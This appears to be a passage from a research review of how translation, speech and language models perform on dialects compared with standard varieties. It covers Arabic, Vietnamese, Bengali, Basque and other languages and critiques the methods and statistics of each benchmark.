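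Their own Arabic scores show the opposite pattern. When translating into English, OpusMT was the weakest of the three systems on Standard Arabic, and it also lost the largest share of that score in all 15 Arabic dialects. On Egyptian Arabic it lost 66%, compared with 24% for Google's system and 11% for NLLB. Arabic accounts for half of the dialects in the translation test. So better systems can have larger dialect gaps, but the data do not support a general rule.

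Extra training on dialect text had equally mixed results. Kantharuban and colleagues trained NLLB and OpusMT further on 30 different amounts of text in Low German and vernacular Malay, the only varieties with enough text for the experiment. In some cases a small amount closed the gap completely. OpusMT improved at translating from Low German but stayed poor at translating into it.

The measure for speech recognition was the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Google's newest speech model had an error rate of 24.6% for Mexican Spanish, 25.2% for the Spanish of Spain and 36.9% for Puerto Rican Spanish. OpenAI's Whisper had error rates above 100% in all eight Arabic dialects, which can happen when a system adds many words that nobody said. In these tests the weakest system varied most between dialects, the opposite of the Finnish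 pattern.

### Similarity, wealth and population

To see which dialects fare worst, Kantharuban and colleagues correlated each dialect's relative performance with facts about its speakers and vocabulary. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The speech columns below reverse the paper's signs so that a positive correlation always goes with better performance. Asterisks mark values the paper reports as statistically significant.

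| Factor | Translation into English | Translation from English | Speech, single-language systems | Speech, multilingual systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of vocabulary | 0.69* | 0.48* | 0.57* | 0.70* |
| Similarity of vowels | – | – | 0.63* | 0.49* |
| Total GDP | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| GDP per person | 0.31* | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.44* |
| Population | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Human Development Index (health, schooling and income) | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.23 |

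For similarity of vocabulary, they ranked the hundred most frequent words in each dialect's test data and compared the ranking with that of the best-performing variety of the same language:

s = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is 100 and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. A word missing from one list gets rank 101 in that list. If the two lists are identical, every d is 0 and s is 1. The more the everyday words differ, the lower s becomes.

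Vocabulary similarity is the only factor that matters in all four columns, which makes sense for systems trained mainly on standard text. Wealth and population are weakly or inconsistently related to performance. Speakers in richer countries had slightly better translation into English but worse speech recognition. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* cites the study as showing that dialects with higher GDP generally do better, which is more than the table supports.

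Correlations over so few dialects are imprecise. If the 30 translation dialects were independent cases, a measured correlation of 0.48 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.15 to 0.72. The 0.11 for total GDP would be compatible with anything from −0.26 to 0.45, so a moderate effect of wealth is still possible. The evidence is weaker still because 16 of the 30 dialects are forms of Arabic, and so are not independent. Wealth and education figures exist only for whole countries, so Kantharuban and colleagues had to leave out dialects such as Kven. With 30 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the usual level, so the asterisk on 0.31 implies that they counted each dialect more than once, presumably once for each system.

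The similarity result could also partly reflect the choice of texts. Google's system scored 19.8 when translating from English into Omani Arabic, close to its 22.1 for Standard Arabic, but only 5.8 for nearby Qatari Arabic. The Arabic data came from religious, media and speech sources, and the Omani portion may have contained a lot of Standard Arabic. That would make it look similar to the standard and easy to translate, regardless of how people in Oman speak.

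### The same questions for newer models

Few studies have repeated such a broad survey with large language models. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three models rate the toxicity of texts in 60 varieties from 10 clusters. The models did worst on agreement with human raters and second worst on consistency between dialects. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* lists work by Ljubešić and colleagues (2024) that found gaps for Cerkno Slovenian, Chakavian Croatian and Torlak Serbian.

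*Global PIQA* (2025) is the closest thing to an update of DIALECTBENCH. More than 350 researchers wrote it, and they have since extended it to 2026 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its parallel part has 103 four-option questions about everyday physical knowledge in 131 varieties. Google's Gemini models translated the questions from English, and native speakers corrected the translations and confirmed that each answer was still right. The team dropped six questions that turned out to be ambiguous. One was about melting and dissolving sugar, and at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both.

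The paper compares languages and regions of the world, not dialects with their standards, but its table of results includes both. These are the scores of the best model for each variety:

| Language | Reference variety (%) | Other varieties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Standard 99 | Jordanian, Lebanese, Palestinian 100; Egyptian, Gulf 99; Syrian, Tunisian 98; Moroccan, Najdi 97; Algerian, Iraqi 96; Yemeni 93 |
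| Slovenian | Standard 100 | Prlekija 99; Cerkno 93 |
| Croatian | Standard 99 | Chakavian 91 |
| Serbian | Standard 100 | Torlak 98 in Cyrillic, 100 in Latin letters |
| Slovak | Standard 100 | Šariš 98 |
| Spanish | Spain 98 | Peru 99; Mexico 97 |
| Portuguese | Brazil 100 | Portugal 100 |
| French | France 100 | Canada 100 |

The 12 Arabic dialects average 97.8%, about 1 point below Standard Arabic. One question is worth about 1 point, so most of these differences amount to one or two questions. The exceptions are Yemeni Arabic, Cerkno and Chakavian, with gaps of 6 to 8 points. Ljubešić and colleagues had already found a gap in the last two. Gaps between languages are still much larger at the bottom of the table, where the best model scored 32% in Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria.

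The Arabic dialects score nearly equally, a better result than the 2.4 to 6.1 points that XLM-R lost in reading comprehension, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The standard questions are easy for a model that answers 99% of them correctly, and easy questions leave little room for a gap to appear. The table also shows the best model for each variety separately, which hides any gaps within a single model. A Yemeni speaker whose model is not the best one for Yemeni Arabic would see a gap larger than 6 points if that model does as well as the others in Standard Arabic.

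## Arabic: the same exam questions in five dialects

Exam questions are harder than those in *Global PIQA*, so they leave more room for a dialect gap to appear. For *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025), translators put 3,135 exam questions into Egyptian, Saudi, Moroccan, Syrian and Emirati Arabic. The paper compares models' results on these translations with their results on the same questions in Modern Standard Arabic and English.

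Many pupils hear exam material explained in dialect. Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, cite classroom studies in which teachers explained science and mathematics in dialect while the textbooks used Modern Standard Arabic. A pupil who asks a chatbot about homework might well write in the teacher's dialect.

### Writing the questions

The four-option questions come from a corrected edition of part of MMLU, the English exam collection, and cover 32 subjects from abstract algebra to virology. A translation company gave each dialect a team in which a translator wrote the first version, a reviewer accepted it or rejected it with a reason, and an adjudicator settled disagreements. Under the guidelines, translators could not use machine translation, and their text was supposed to read like a conversation with a friend. They spelled words as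 they normally would and kept standard terms that dialect speakers would use.

One question is whether traits change with age. The correct answer is "They change a little", and one wrong answer is "Only for women".

| Version | Question | Word for word | "They change a little" | "Only for women" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | *hal tataghayyaru s-simāt maʿa t-taqaddum fi l-ʿumr?* | do change the traits with the advance in age? | *tataghayyaru qalīlan* | *faqaṭ ladā n-nisāʾ* |
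| Egyptian | *hal is-sifāt ish-shakhsiyya bi-titghayyar lamma l-wāhid bi-yikbar fi s-sinn?* | do the personal qualities change when one grows in age? | *bi-titghayyar shuwayya* | *bass ʿand is-sittāt* |
| Moroccan | *wāsh kaytbeddlu s-simāt (dyāl sh-shakhsiyya) mʿa t-taqaddum f-l-ʿumr?* | do change the traits (of the personality) with the advance in age? | *katbeddel shwiyya* | *ghīr ʿand l-ʿyālāt* |

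The Moroccan version uses its own question word and its own words for "change", "only" and "women", but it keeps the Standard Arabic *simāt* and *taqaddum*. The Egyptian version keeps the standard question word *hal*. The Emirati version is even closer to the standard, with "only for women" and "quite a lot" in ordinary Standard Arabic. Text this close to the standard probably produces a smaller performance gap than everyday messages would.

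To check quality, native speakers scored 32 questions per dialect from 1 to 5. About 5% of the translations contained inaccuracies, and the average score was above 4 for every dialect except Emirati, at 3.94. Some Emirati questions used Saudi words, and some Syrian ones conveyed the general idea of the English rather than its wording, so both sets went through a second round of revision. The translators' backgrounds may explain the Saudi words. Three Palestinians living in the Emirates produced the Emirati version, and three Syrians who had lived in Saudi Arabia for years produced the Saudi one.

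### Scores of the 19 open models

Altakrori and colleagues tested 19 models that anyone can download, with 1.6 to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They took the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the models could not reason step by step. The similarity column shows the number of words that appear in both the dialect and the standard version, divided by the number that appear in either.

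| Version | Similarity to the standard | Average score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 62.8 | – |
| Standard Arabic | 1 | 51.9 | – |
| Emirati | 0.61 | 49.8 | 2.1 |
| Egyptian | 0.59 | 48.9 | 3.0 |
| Saudi | 0.70 | 48.2 | 3.7 |
| Syrian | 0.51 | 46.6 | 5.3 |
| Moroccan | 0.41 | 45.0 | 6.9 |

The five dialects average 47.7%, which is 4.2 points, or 8%, below Standard Arabic. All 19 models scored lower in every dialect than in Standard Arabic. The gap is larger for dialects that share less vocabulary with the standard, a pattern Kantharuban and colleagues also found for translation. Saudi Arabic is the one exception. An earlier study of travel phrases had placed it much further from the standard. Altakrori and colleagues suggest that technical exam language accounts for the difference, though Syrian translators writing in Saudi Arabic may also have relied on Standard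 Arabic.

Rewording is a weaker explanation for the gap here than it was for ReDial, where the standard version kept its original wording, because both Arabic versions are translations from English. Translation errors could explain some of the gap. If 5% of the dialect questions had become unanswerable, a model that scores 51.9% in Standard Arabic would have to guess on those, with 25% accuracy, and would lose about 0.05 × (51.9 − 25) = 1.3 points, less than a third of the gap.

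The language gap between English and Standard Arabic is much larger, at 10.9 points. An Egyptian who writes in dialect gets answers that are 13.9 points less accurate than an English speaker's, but only 3.0 of those points come from the dialect. Some of the language gap may be an artefact, because MMLU is public and the models may have been trained on the English questions.

The average also combines very different models. Qwen3 4B scored 65.5% in English and 31.2% in Standard Arabic, not far above chance, and Mistral 7B dropped from 62.8% to 38.0%. But for five of the 19 models, scores fell more from Standard Arabic to the dialects than from English to Standard Arabic. These five include all three models in the Jais family, which its developers built for Arabic and English. Jais 13B scored 55.3% in English, 52.0% in Standard Arabic and 47.0% in the dialects. Its gap between English and Standard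 Arabic is small partly because its English is weak.

Altakrori and colleagues later added two models from the next Jais generation, which provide the best evidence on whether size and Arabic training close the gap. *Jais 2* (2026), the developers' report, describes training from scratch on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic, then on instructions covering 17 dialects. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.0% in Standard Arabic and 55.3% in the dialects, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.7% and 67.2%. The larger model scored about 12 points higher in both, but the gap only narrowed from 3.7 points to 3.5.

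### Naming the dialect

A model might do better if it knew which dialect it was reading. Altakrori and colleagues first asked the 19 models to identify the variety of each question from a list of six, where guessing would get about 17% right. The models recognised 60.2% of the standard questions but only 18.4% of the dialect ones, including 8.2% of the Saudi and 5.8% of the Emirati. They probably often answered "standard" regardless of the text. CAMeL Tools, a program built for Arabic, identified 52.4% of the dialect questions but only about 30% of the Saudi and Emirati ones, so some of the questions may not contain enough clues. Models that were better at identifying dialects were only slightly better at answering questions written in them, and with 19 models the correlation of 0.43 could be due to chance.

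The researchers then named the dialect in the prompt, for instance by introducing questions about abstract algebra "in the Egyptian dialect". This lowered the dialect scores by 2.0 points on average. Two models from Google's Gemma 3 family lost the most, 9.9 and 7.4 points, while the other 17 lost 1.2 on average. The label adds no information about algebra, and it may push a small model toward text about dialects rather than answers to exam questions.

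### Translating the question first

Translating each question into English first could help a model that is better in English than in Arabic. Altakrori and colleagues tried this with Google Translate, and the average score on the dialect questions rose by 5.6 points. They attribute most of the gain to Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B, which had lost the most between English and Arabic and gained 27.4 and 17.9 points from translation. But these two models account for about 42% of the total gain, and the other 17 gained 3.6 points on average. Models built for Arabic gained the least, with Jais 13B improving by 0.6 points and Yehia 7B not at all.

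However, translation barely narrowed the dialect gap, from 4.2 points to 3.9. Google Translate raised the dialect average to 53.3%, but it also raised the Standard Arabic score, from 51.9% to 57.2%. Translating the questions avoided the models' weakness in Arabic, but the dialect questions still scored lower, now presumably because of translation errors.

Translator quality matters a great deal. With MADLAD-400, an open translation model from Google, dialect scores fell by 1.1 points on average and Moroccan scores by 4.0. Gemma 3 12B, one of the strongest models in the test, lost 6.3 points.

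Translating the questions into Standard Arabic raised scores by only 0.3 points with Google Translate and lowered them by 4.5 with MADLAD. The researchers translated through English, so errors from two translations could add up. Newer language models can translate directly. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 translate dialogues from 13 dialects straight into Standard Arabic. Its translations averaged 4.77 out of 5 for overall quality, against 4.18 for human-written versions. GPT-5 was also the judge, though, and may have favoured its own style. Nobody in these studies tested whether translating exam questions directly into Standard Arabic narrows the gap.

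A chatbot may need to translate its answer into dialect as well as translate the user's question. Kantharuban and colleagues found that systems are much worse at translating into dialect than from it.

### Machine translation corrected by people

Because translating thousands of questions by hand is expensive, Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) started from machine drafts in *AraDiCE*. They used Google Translate to put English test sets into Standard Arabic. No public system translated from Standard Arabic into the dialects, so they trained the translation model NLLB further on dialect text and used it to produce Egyptian and Levantine versions. 32 native speakers corrected about 45,000 items. Only one person worked on each item, and experts reviewed a random sample.

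AraDiCE also uses ArabicMMLU, a set of questions originally written in Standard Arabic for school and professional exams in Arab countries. DialectalArabicMMLU, by contrast, inherits subjects such as US history and US foreign policy, which few people would ask about in Syrian Arabic.

The results follow the same pattern as those from the hand-translated test. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, Llama 3 8B scored 85% in English, 74% in Standard Arabic, 73% in Egyptian and 71% in Levantine. On a reading comprehension test, Jais 13B scored 57% in Standard Arabic and 49% in both Egyptian and Levantine. The main tests covered four open models with at most 13 billion parameters.

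Correcting a draft can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. The draft began as Standard Arabic, and correctors tend to leave acceptable wording alone, so the result is probably closer to the standard than free writing would be. Mistakes that the single corrector missed would make the dialect version harder. Mousi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not comprehensively review all the data.

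AraDiCE includes a small regional-knowledge test of 30 questions whose answers differ between countries, asked in the dialects of six countries. Llama 3 and Mistral scored close to chance. When asked for the highest mountain in Jordan, Llama 3 named one in Saudi Arabia.

### Closed models

The largest commercial models have much smaller gaps on average, but they still do worse in some dialects, most of all Moroccan. This evidence comes from other tests because Altakrori and colleagues left out closed models, which companies offer only as a service.

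Al Kautsar and colleagues built ArabCulture-Dialogue, a set of 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in both Standard Arabic and the country's dialect. The model has to pick the one culturally appropriate reply out of three. An OpenAI model drafted the Standard Arabic versions. Then 26 native speakers, two per country, rewrote them and translated them into dialect without AI. In early drafts the correct reply was often longer than the others or opened with a phrase that gave it away, so the speakers revised all three options to remove these clues.

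Abo Mokh and colleagues built the other test, with 250 school mathematics problems in standard Arabic and five dialects, and ran 11 models on it. The table gives accuracy in percent for both tests. The dialect column averages all the dialects in each test.

| Test | Model | Standard | Dialects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | GPT-5 | 94.3 | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| Conversations | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 93.9 | 0.3 |
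| Conversations | average of ten small open models | 55.0 | 51.2 | 3.8 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 1.1 |
| Mathematics | average of the other ten models | 68.0 | 62.2 | 5.8 |

MBZUAI, the university where most of the researchers work, says in *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026) that every model did worse in dialect. But on multiple choice, GPT-5 did slightly better in dialect, and the small model Qwen3 8B showed no difference, scoring near the chance level of 33%.

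GPT-5's advantage in dialect comes partly from conversations about customs specific to one country, where it scored 92.4% in dialect and 90.8% in standard Arabic. Dialect wording may reveal which country a conversation is set in. When the prompt named the country and region, GPT-5 scored 92.3% in dialect and 92.7% in standard Arabic on the same conversations. Naming the place also raised the scores of most small models, because the right answer here depends on the place, whereas the dialect label in the exam test did not raise them. With the place named, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall gap between dialect and standard Arabic was 1.1 points.

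Language models are better at understanding dialect than producing it. A language-identification program classified GPT-5's replies as the requested country's dialect only 45% of the time. *AL-QASIDA* (2025) attributes such failures in earlier models more to a tendency to avoid dialect than to poor fluency.

GPT-5.4's mathematics scores varied widely between dialects, which its average does not show. It scored 93.2% in Jordanian and 92.0% in Emirati, above its score in Standard Arabic, but 85.6% in Saudi and 84.4% in Moroccan. It got 39 of the 250 problems wrong in Moroccan, compared with 25 in Standard Arabic. All 11 models scored lower in both Saudi and Moroccan than in Standard Arabic. Qwen2.5 7B had the widest gap, solving 75.6% of the problems in Standard Arabic and 38.8% in Moroccan.

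Some of these differences may come from the translations. Before testing, in-house reviewers corrected 49.6% of the Standard Arabic problems, 36.0% of the Moroccan ones and 4.0% of the Saudi ones, mostly because translators had misread English phrases for mathematical relationships. The reviewer for every variety was a native speaker of Palestinian Arabic. The Saudi problems may have received fewer corrections because their translators were better, or because a reviewer from elsewhere missed errors. Any missed errors would make every model lose the same points.

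Abo Mokh and colleagues also made a second version of each problem with local names, places, currencies and numerals. Across all six varieties, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on the localized version (89.7% against 89.1%), while the average of all 11 models fell from 65.5% to 63.4%. Gemma 4 26B got one version right and the other wrong in 5.6% of pairs, but its average accuracy changed by only 0.3 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. A few answers that change between right and wrong across two versions are therefore weak evidence of a dialect gap, unless most change in the same direction.

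Multiple-choice tests may also understate the gap. Bhatti and Alam (2025), in *Beyond MCQ*, used GPT-4.1 to translate questions about Arab culture into four dialects, then tested models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They report that models do worse in dialect, and that writing an answer is harder for them than choosing one, especially in dialect. But they used GPT-4.1's unedited translations, so translation errors may account for part of the result. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini models did better in Tunisian than Qwen and Mistral models, but worse than they do in well-resourced languages. It did not measure the gap between Tunisian and Standard Arabic.

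The differences are even larger for speech. In *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of how well models understand recordings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.0% on both Najdi Arabic, from central Saudi Arabia, and Mesopotamian Arabic, but 70.25% on Moroccan. Moroccan was the hardest Arabic dialect for the systems overall, and almost all the other systems did far worse on it than Gemini.

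## Vietnamese, Bengali and other languages: the same questions rewritten in dialect

Vietnamese has a parallel test built much like the Arabic ones, and the results look similar. Small models lose several points in the dialects furthest from standard Vietnamese, while GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested, loses at most two. Results in Bengali, Basque, Spanish and Korean vary more, partly because researchers wrote and scored the questions in very different ways.

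### Six regional forms of Vietnamese

Written standard Vietnamese is close to the speech of the north. Speakers elsewhere, especially in the central provinces, use different pronouns, question words and sentence particles. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) builds the benchmark VialectBench from 100 questions in each of four Vietnamese datasets. The model has to name the emotion in a social media post, decide whether a statement follows from a news text, find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, or answer a multiple-choice question about a literary text from school.

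Speakers from six regions, who had passed a trial round, rewrote each of the 400 questions in their own dialect of Vietnamese. They changed the post, statement or question and left the longer passages in standard Vietnamese, so much of the test resembles a person asking in dialect about a standard text. The table's perplexity column shows how much less predictable the rewrites were than the originals for one very small language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B.

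| Regional form | Perplexity relative to the standard | Average gap of ten models (points) | Gap of GPT-4o (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Southern (Ho Chi Minh City, Mekong Delta) | 1.49 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| South-Central (Da Nang to Binh Thuan) | 1.90 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| North-Central I (Thanh Hoa) | 1.91 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| North-Central II (Nghe An, Ha Tinh) | 2.73 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
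| North-Central III (the provinces around Hue) | 3.33 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

The other nine models are open ones with at most 9 billion parameters. The ten models averaged 62.2% in standard Vietnamese and 2.82 points lower in the regional forms. The less predictable a regional form was for the small model, the more points the ten lost, with one tiny exception. All ten scored lower in the form spoken around Hue, where the average loss was 6.17 points.

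The northern version is also a rough control for rewording, which the English tests lacked. Northern speakers rewrote the same questions under the same rules, and scores rose by 0.42 points, or fewer than two questions in 400. Rewriting alone therefore does not seem to have lowered scores, and most of the loss in the central forms probably comes from the dialect. The control is imperfect because the northern writers may have changed the questions less.

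Scores fell most on finding an answer in a passage, by 5.2 points on average and by 9.8 points for the dialect spoken around Hue. In this task, the model has to match a question in dialect to a passage in standard Vietnamese. Mistral 7B fell from 54.3 to 30.5 when the questions were in the Nghe An and Ha Tinh dialect, while GPT-4o rose from 83.2 to 86.2 on the same questions.

Some of the small gaps mean little. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored exactly 33% on all seven versions of the inference task, the score it would get by giving the same answer every time. Vistral 7B, a model made for Vietnamese, has an average gap of only 1.5 points, but it scored 19% on the standard version of that task, far below the 33% expected by chance. The models had to answer in a fixed machine-readable format, which Vistral may have failed to follow.

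Two features of the test could make the gap look larger than it is. Tran and colleagues chose questions rich in words that vary by region, and ordinary messages would contain fewer. Their reviewers also judged that 6.5% of the rewrites had lost the original meaning. If those rewrites stayed in the test and the models could only guess on them, the loss would be 0.065 × (62 − 18) ≈ 2.9 points, as large as the whole average gap. Here 18% is roughly the average chance level of the four tasks. This loss is an upper limit, since a question whose meaning has shifted slightly often keeps the same answer. Bad rewrites can't explain the differences between regions unless most of them came from the centre.

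### Prediction flips and chance

A *prediction flip* is a case where a model's answer changes when only the variety of the question changes. Tran and colleagues count the harmful ones, where the model was right in standard Vietnamese and wrong in the dialect. In the four central forms, harmful flips made up 6.54% of the question pairs on average. But scores in those forms fell by only 3.9 points, so the models must also have corrected some answers that they had got wrong in the standard:

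gap = harmful flips − helpful flips

This puts the helpful flips at about 2.6% of the pairs. The figure is approximate because the flips and the scores use slightly different rules for the passage task. The models therefore gained about two correct answers for every five they lost. Counting only harmful flips overstates the drop in accuracy, as the Cornell and Apple paper's headline figure of 20% did for English.

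The number of flips also determines how large a gap could arise by chance. If the dialect made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With m flips, the difference between losses and gains would stay within about 2√m in 95% of cases. About 9% of the pairs flipped in the central forms. At that rate, a task of 100 questions would have about 9 flips, and chance alone could produce a difference of 6 questions, or 6 points. All 400 questions together would have about 37 flips, and chance could produce a difference of about 12 questions, or 3 points.

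GPT-4o lost at most 5 points on any single task and at most 2.0 points overall, so its results are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of 4 points in some regions. The average loss of 6.17 points around Hue, or about 25 questions per model, is too large to be this kind of chance variation. But all ten models answered the same rewritten questions, so a batch of poor rewrites would have lowered all ten scores together.

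### Bengali answers scored by a model

The largest Bengali test, *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit and colleagues, 2026), measured how much worse a model's answers become when the questions are in dialect, without checking them against an answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 400 short questions in standard Bengali, such as what an object is for or how two things differ. The open model Gemma 3 27B drafted most of the translations into nine dialects, using sentence pairs from existing collections as examples. Native speakers of each dialect translated the rest and corrected every draft.

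Nineteen open models answered the questions in standard Bengali and in all nine dialects. Each dialect prompt asked, in the dialect, for an answer in standard Bengali. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then acted as judge. It saw the question and the model's answer in both versions, and rated from 0 to 5 how far it agreed with five statements about the dialect answer. The score adds up the ratings L with weights w:

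score = Σ w × L / 5

The weights are 3 for understanding the question, 2.5 for being as accurate as the standard answer, 2 for covering as much, 1.5 for clarity and 1 for suitable length, so the maximum is 10. An answer with 3 out of 5 on both accuracy and coverage and full marks on the rest would score 3 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 1 = 8.2.

Averaged over the 19 models, the highest scores were 7.68 for Tangail, 7.62 for Rangpur and 7.57 for Mymensingh. Sylhet scored 6.73, Noakhali 6.66 and Chittagong, by far the lowest, 5.44. Definition questions had the lowest average, 5.68, compared with at least 7.2 for the other three types. A definition question often depends on a single term, and a model that doesn't recognise the term has no other clues to its meaning.

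Larger models usually scored much higher up to about 30 billion parameters, but not consistently beyond that. Qwen3 improved from 7.30 with 4 billion parameters to 8.67 with 32 billion, then dropped to 8.25 with 235 billion. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 8.70 with 20 billion and 8.20 with 120 billion, mostly because its Chittagong score fell from 8.32 to 5.12.

The judge's method may explain part of the reversal. A large model probably writes a fuller and more accurate answer to the standard Bengali question, so its answer to the dialect question has more to match. The judge also gave zero to any answer written mainly in another script. A model that understood a Chittagong question but replied in English, missing the instruction to use standard Bengali, would therefore score the same as one that understood none of it.

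This kind of relative scoring shows whether the dialect made a model's answer worse, and it works for open questions that have no single correct wording. It doesn't measure how good the answers are, so, as Sami and colleagues acknowledge, a model equally wrong in both versions shows no loss. A dialect answer that is better than the standard one can't score above 10, so improvements don't offset losses as they do in an ordinary gap.

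Tangail's score of 7.68 does not mean that its speakers lose 23% of the quality, because a model would probably also answer a reworded standard Bengali question a little differently, and the judge would take off points for that. Without a score for questions reworded within standard Bengali, we don't know how far below 10 the baseline lies. The comparison between dialects is more reliable, because the 2.2-point gap between Tangail and Chittagong comes from the same models, questions and judge.

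To check the judge, the researchers had people re-examine every rating it had marked as medium or low confidence, and had a second model, gpt-oss-20b, rate the same answers. The two models agreed fairly well, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical scores, though their scores for an answer still differed by 0.9 points on average. Gemma 3 27B scored highest of the 19 models, at 8.71, but it had also drafted the dialect questions, and their wording may have favored it even after correction.

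For *5-DIALECTS-BN*, another Bengali collection, Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) gathered 6,000 utterances in five dialects from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and regional news features, and native speakers rejected about a third of the candidates. The published scores average the five dialects with standard Bengali, so they can't be used to measure the gap between them. People in South Asia usually type dialectal Bengali in Latin letters, and every model translated it into English less well in that form than in Bengali script. On BLEU, the word-matching score for translations, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 46.4 to 40.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 38.0 to 24.6. Tests that present dialect questions only in Bengali script don't measure this loss.

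### Basque and Spanish: the same content in two languages

Basque got its written standard only in 1968, and its dialects differ from that standard far more than the varieties of Spanish differ from standard Spanish. Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2025), in *Lost in Variation?*, tested both languages with the same content. They started from 621 Basque sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Twelve speakers rewrote these in the Western, Central and Navarrese dialects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the original pairs into Spanish, and six speakers adapted the translations to the Spanish of Cuba, Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife.

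In the best setting for each language, the gap was large in Basque and close to zero in Spanish. Some pairs had several dialect versions, so the cleanest comparison keeps one version of each. On that set, Gemma 2 27B fell from 68.3% in standard Basque to 60.4% in the dialects. Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.3% in standard Spanish and 77.1% in the other varieties, a difference of one pair out of 621. Bengoetxea and colleagues describe both results as highly significant, which can't be right for a single pair. Their test may have measured whether the model tended to get the same pairs right in both versions, rather than whether its accuracy differed between them.

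The Spanish result depends heavily on the prompt. With all the rewrites included, Llama's gap was 0.2 points when the prompt contained a few solved examples, 1.8 when the model reasoned step by step, and 7.9 when the prompt was a plain question without examples. A study that uses only one prompt could therefore report either a serious problem or none.

Spelling also affected the results. The speakers from Ecuador and Uruguay replaced words and verb forms but kept the standard spelling. Those who adapted the text for Cuba, Andalusia and Tenerife mostly spelled words by ear, so that *esta despedida inesperada* ("this unexpected farewell") became *ehta dehpedía inehperá*. An older model, XLM-R, did worse on these versions, although they were closer to the original letter by letter. Most Andalusians use standard spelling even though they speak like this, so the test probably exaggerates how hard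 their ordinary messages are for models. Some of the speakers had trouble adding any regional features to the sentences, which suggests that the written varieties of Spanish are similar.

Training on Basque may help with its dialects. Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) ran a second test in *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, asking models whether a five-sentence story was plausible. In one implausible story, George puts a glass in the microwave and only then fills it with water. The test has 356 stories, each in both standard Basque and the Western dialect. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 84.8% in standard Basque to 74.2% in the dialect, a difference of 38 stories. Latxa 70B, a version of the same model with extra training on Basque, fell from 81.5% to 80.3%, a difference of 4 stories.

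But Latxa had also written the Western text, and a model is likely to do well on wording it produced itself, so the contrast between 38 stories and 4 can't be attributed to training alone. A linguist who speaks the dialect checked the text and found mostly genuine features, along with a few errors such as the invented word *totame* for *tomate* ("tomato"). The results for the other six models show little either way. Two thirds of the stories are implausible, so a model that always answered "implausible" would score 67%, and none of the six beat that.

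Models differ in how well they can write a dialect. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) describes Gemma 2's attempts at Bavarian as pseudo-Bavarian. A test made from such text would measure how models handle a variety that nobody speaks.

The habits of human writers can also affect a dialect test. For a new version of the inference test, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026), in *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources*, had one native speaker per dialect adapt about 5,000 pairs into Western, Central and Navarrese-Lapurdian Basque. They counted how many letters had to change to turn each standard sentence into its dialect version. The average was 15.6 for Western and 24.7 for Central, even though the standard is based largely on Central and the earlier test had found Western further from the standard. The Central writer had often changed the word order,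 while the Western writer had mostly kept it. Because each dialect had only one writer, a difference in scores between two dialects could come from such habits.

### Korean, Japanese, Hindi and South Slavic

Language models appear to perform only slightly worse in North Korean than in South Korean. *North or South?* (2026) compares 14 models on questions in English, South Korean and North Korean, and average accuracy was 42%, 40% and 38%. Accuracy was low enough in all three that the general difficulty of the questions matters more than the variety. Two models from South Korean companies, K-EXAONE and HCX-007, were among the weakest in all three. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) notes that earlier research on regional dialects within South Korea dealt almost entirely with the dialect of Jeju island.

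*Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's BLEU score on dialect input by its score on standard input, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. Tsugaru and Akita, dialects from the far north of Japan's main island, had ratios among the lowest even when the input was text, probably because they use many words that are rare in standard Japanese. Extra training on dialect sentences usually raised the ratio.

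A higher ratio can mislead, however, because the training also changed the scores in standard Japanese. If a model scores 40 in standard Japanese and 20 in a dialect, the ratio is 0.5. If training then lowers the standard score to 30 and leaves the dialect score at 20, the ratio rises to 0.67 without any benefit to dialect speakers.

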